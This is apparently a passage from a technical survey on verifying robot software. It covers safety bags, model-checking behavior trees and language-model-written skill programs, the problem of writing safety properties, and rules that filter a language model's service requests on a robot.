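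A safety bag is a separate component that checks commands before they reach the motors and replaces dangerous ones. Ingrand's 2019 slides list Minnie's SafetyPilot component, which has a StopIfObstacle service and a task that runs every 50 ms. A safety bag for the robot in the example would stop the robot whenever a laser detected anything within 1.4 m in the robot's path, regardless of the neural network's output.

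With the safety bag in place, the timed model can let the network produce any output at any time, and TINA can still prove that a close laser reading always leads to a stop within 0.2 s. The safety bag's code can be a short comparison of numbers, which a tool like Frama-C can check. The safety bag checks the values the laser measured, unlike a monitor that only tests whether data arrive on time.

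The shield protects only against dangers that a simple sensor can measure. A laser may miss a glass door, and it cannot detect a child behind a parked car. For rules such as stopping at a red light, engineers may have no simpler sensor to use instead.

### Programs written by a language model

Unlike a detector or a motor policy, a language model can turn an instruction such as "search the field, and land if the battery becomes critical" into a plan, a skill program or a behavior tree. The output is in a language with a defined meaning, so a model checker can examine it in the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it.

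Such a check is useful because a faulty program can look reasonable. The human-written behavior tree for the drone survey skips its battery reading while the drone flies to the charging station. Serbinowska and colleagues recreated the tree as closely as BehaVerify's rules allow and added the property that a critical battery always activates the landing action. nuXmv returned a counterexample showing this fault. A language model could easily make the same mistake, since the tree contains a battery check and the only problem is when it runs.

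The counterexample can also be returned to the language model to prompt a correction. The VASO system already does something similar with the rules for its machine-written skills.

If a language model writes a new program for every mission, the robot has to wait while each one is checked, so speed matters more than it does for a program that engineers check once before deployment. The Proskill program for the drone survey took almost five days to check. BehaVerify took 87 seconds on a laptop to prove a height limit for its version of the drone tree, and half a second after its developers rewrote the tree to react to changes on every tick. BT2FIACRE gave no result within five minutes on the same laptop. However, BehaVerify has no built-in action durations, so it avoids some of the timing that makes the FIACRE models slow to check.

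Obtaining suitable properties is the harder problem. If the language model generates both the program and the properties, both can contain the same misinterpretation of the instruction, and the proof will still succeed. The model can also generate a property that is true of any program. It is safer for engineers to write a fixed set of safety properties for the robot and check every new program against them. This can guarantee that the drone tries to land when its battery is critical, but not that it searches the field the user meant.

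A much larger machine-written program, though not one for a robot, competed in VNN-COMP 2026. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8, to create a neural-network verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second, with 3,108 solved cases in the main track and no penalties. This is strong evidence that a language model can write complex verification software, but the evidence comes from testing. Anyone can confirm a counterexample that Vibecheck finds by running the network, but users have to trust the program when it reports that a property holds.

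In a network that turns camera images directly into motor commands, the decisions are spread over millions or billions of weights. No line of code sets when to land, and there is no branch that a model checker could find unreachable. Engineers can measure how often the network fails, and they can put a shield or a safety bag between it and the motors.

Some robots use a language model in a third way, as a client that chooses the next service while the robot runs. There is no complete program to check in advance, but each request is explicit. The GenoM models already cover this case for a single component, because their unrestricted client can send any request at any time. A deadline that TINA proves with that client also holds when a language model sends the requests. Rules like those on the rover Dala can reject a language model's request to drive while the robot is taking a high-resolution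 picture. Neither the proof nor the rules can ensure that a permitted sequence of requests completes the mission.
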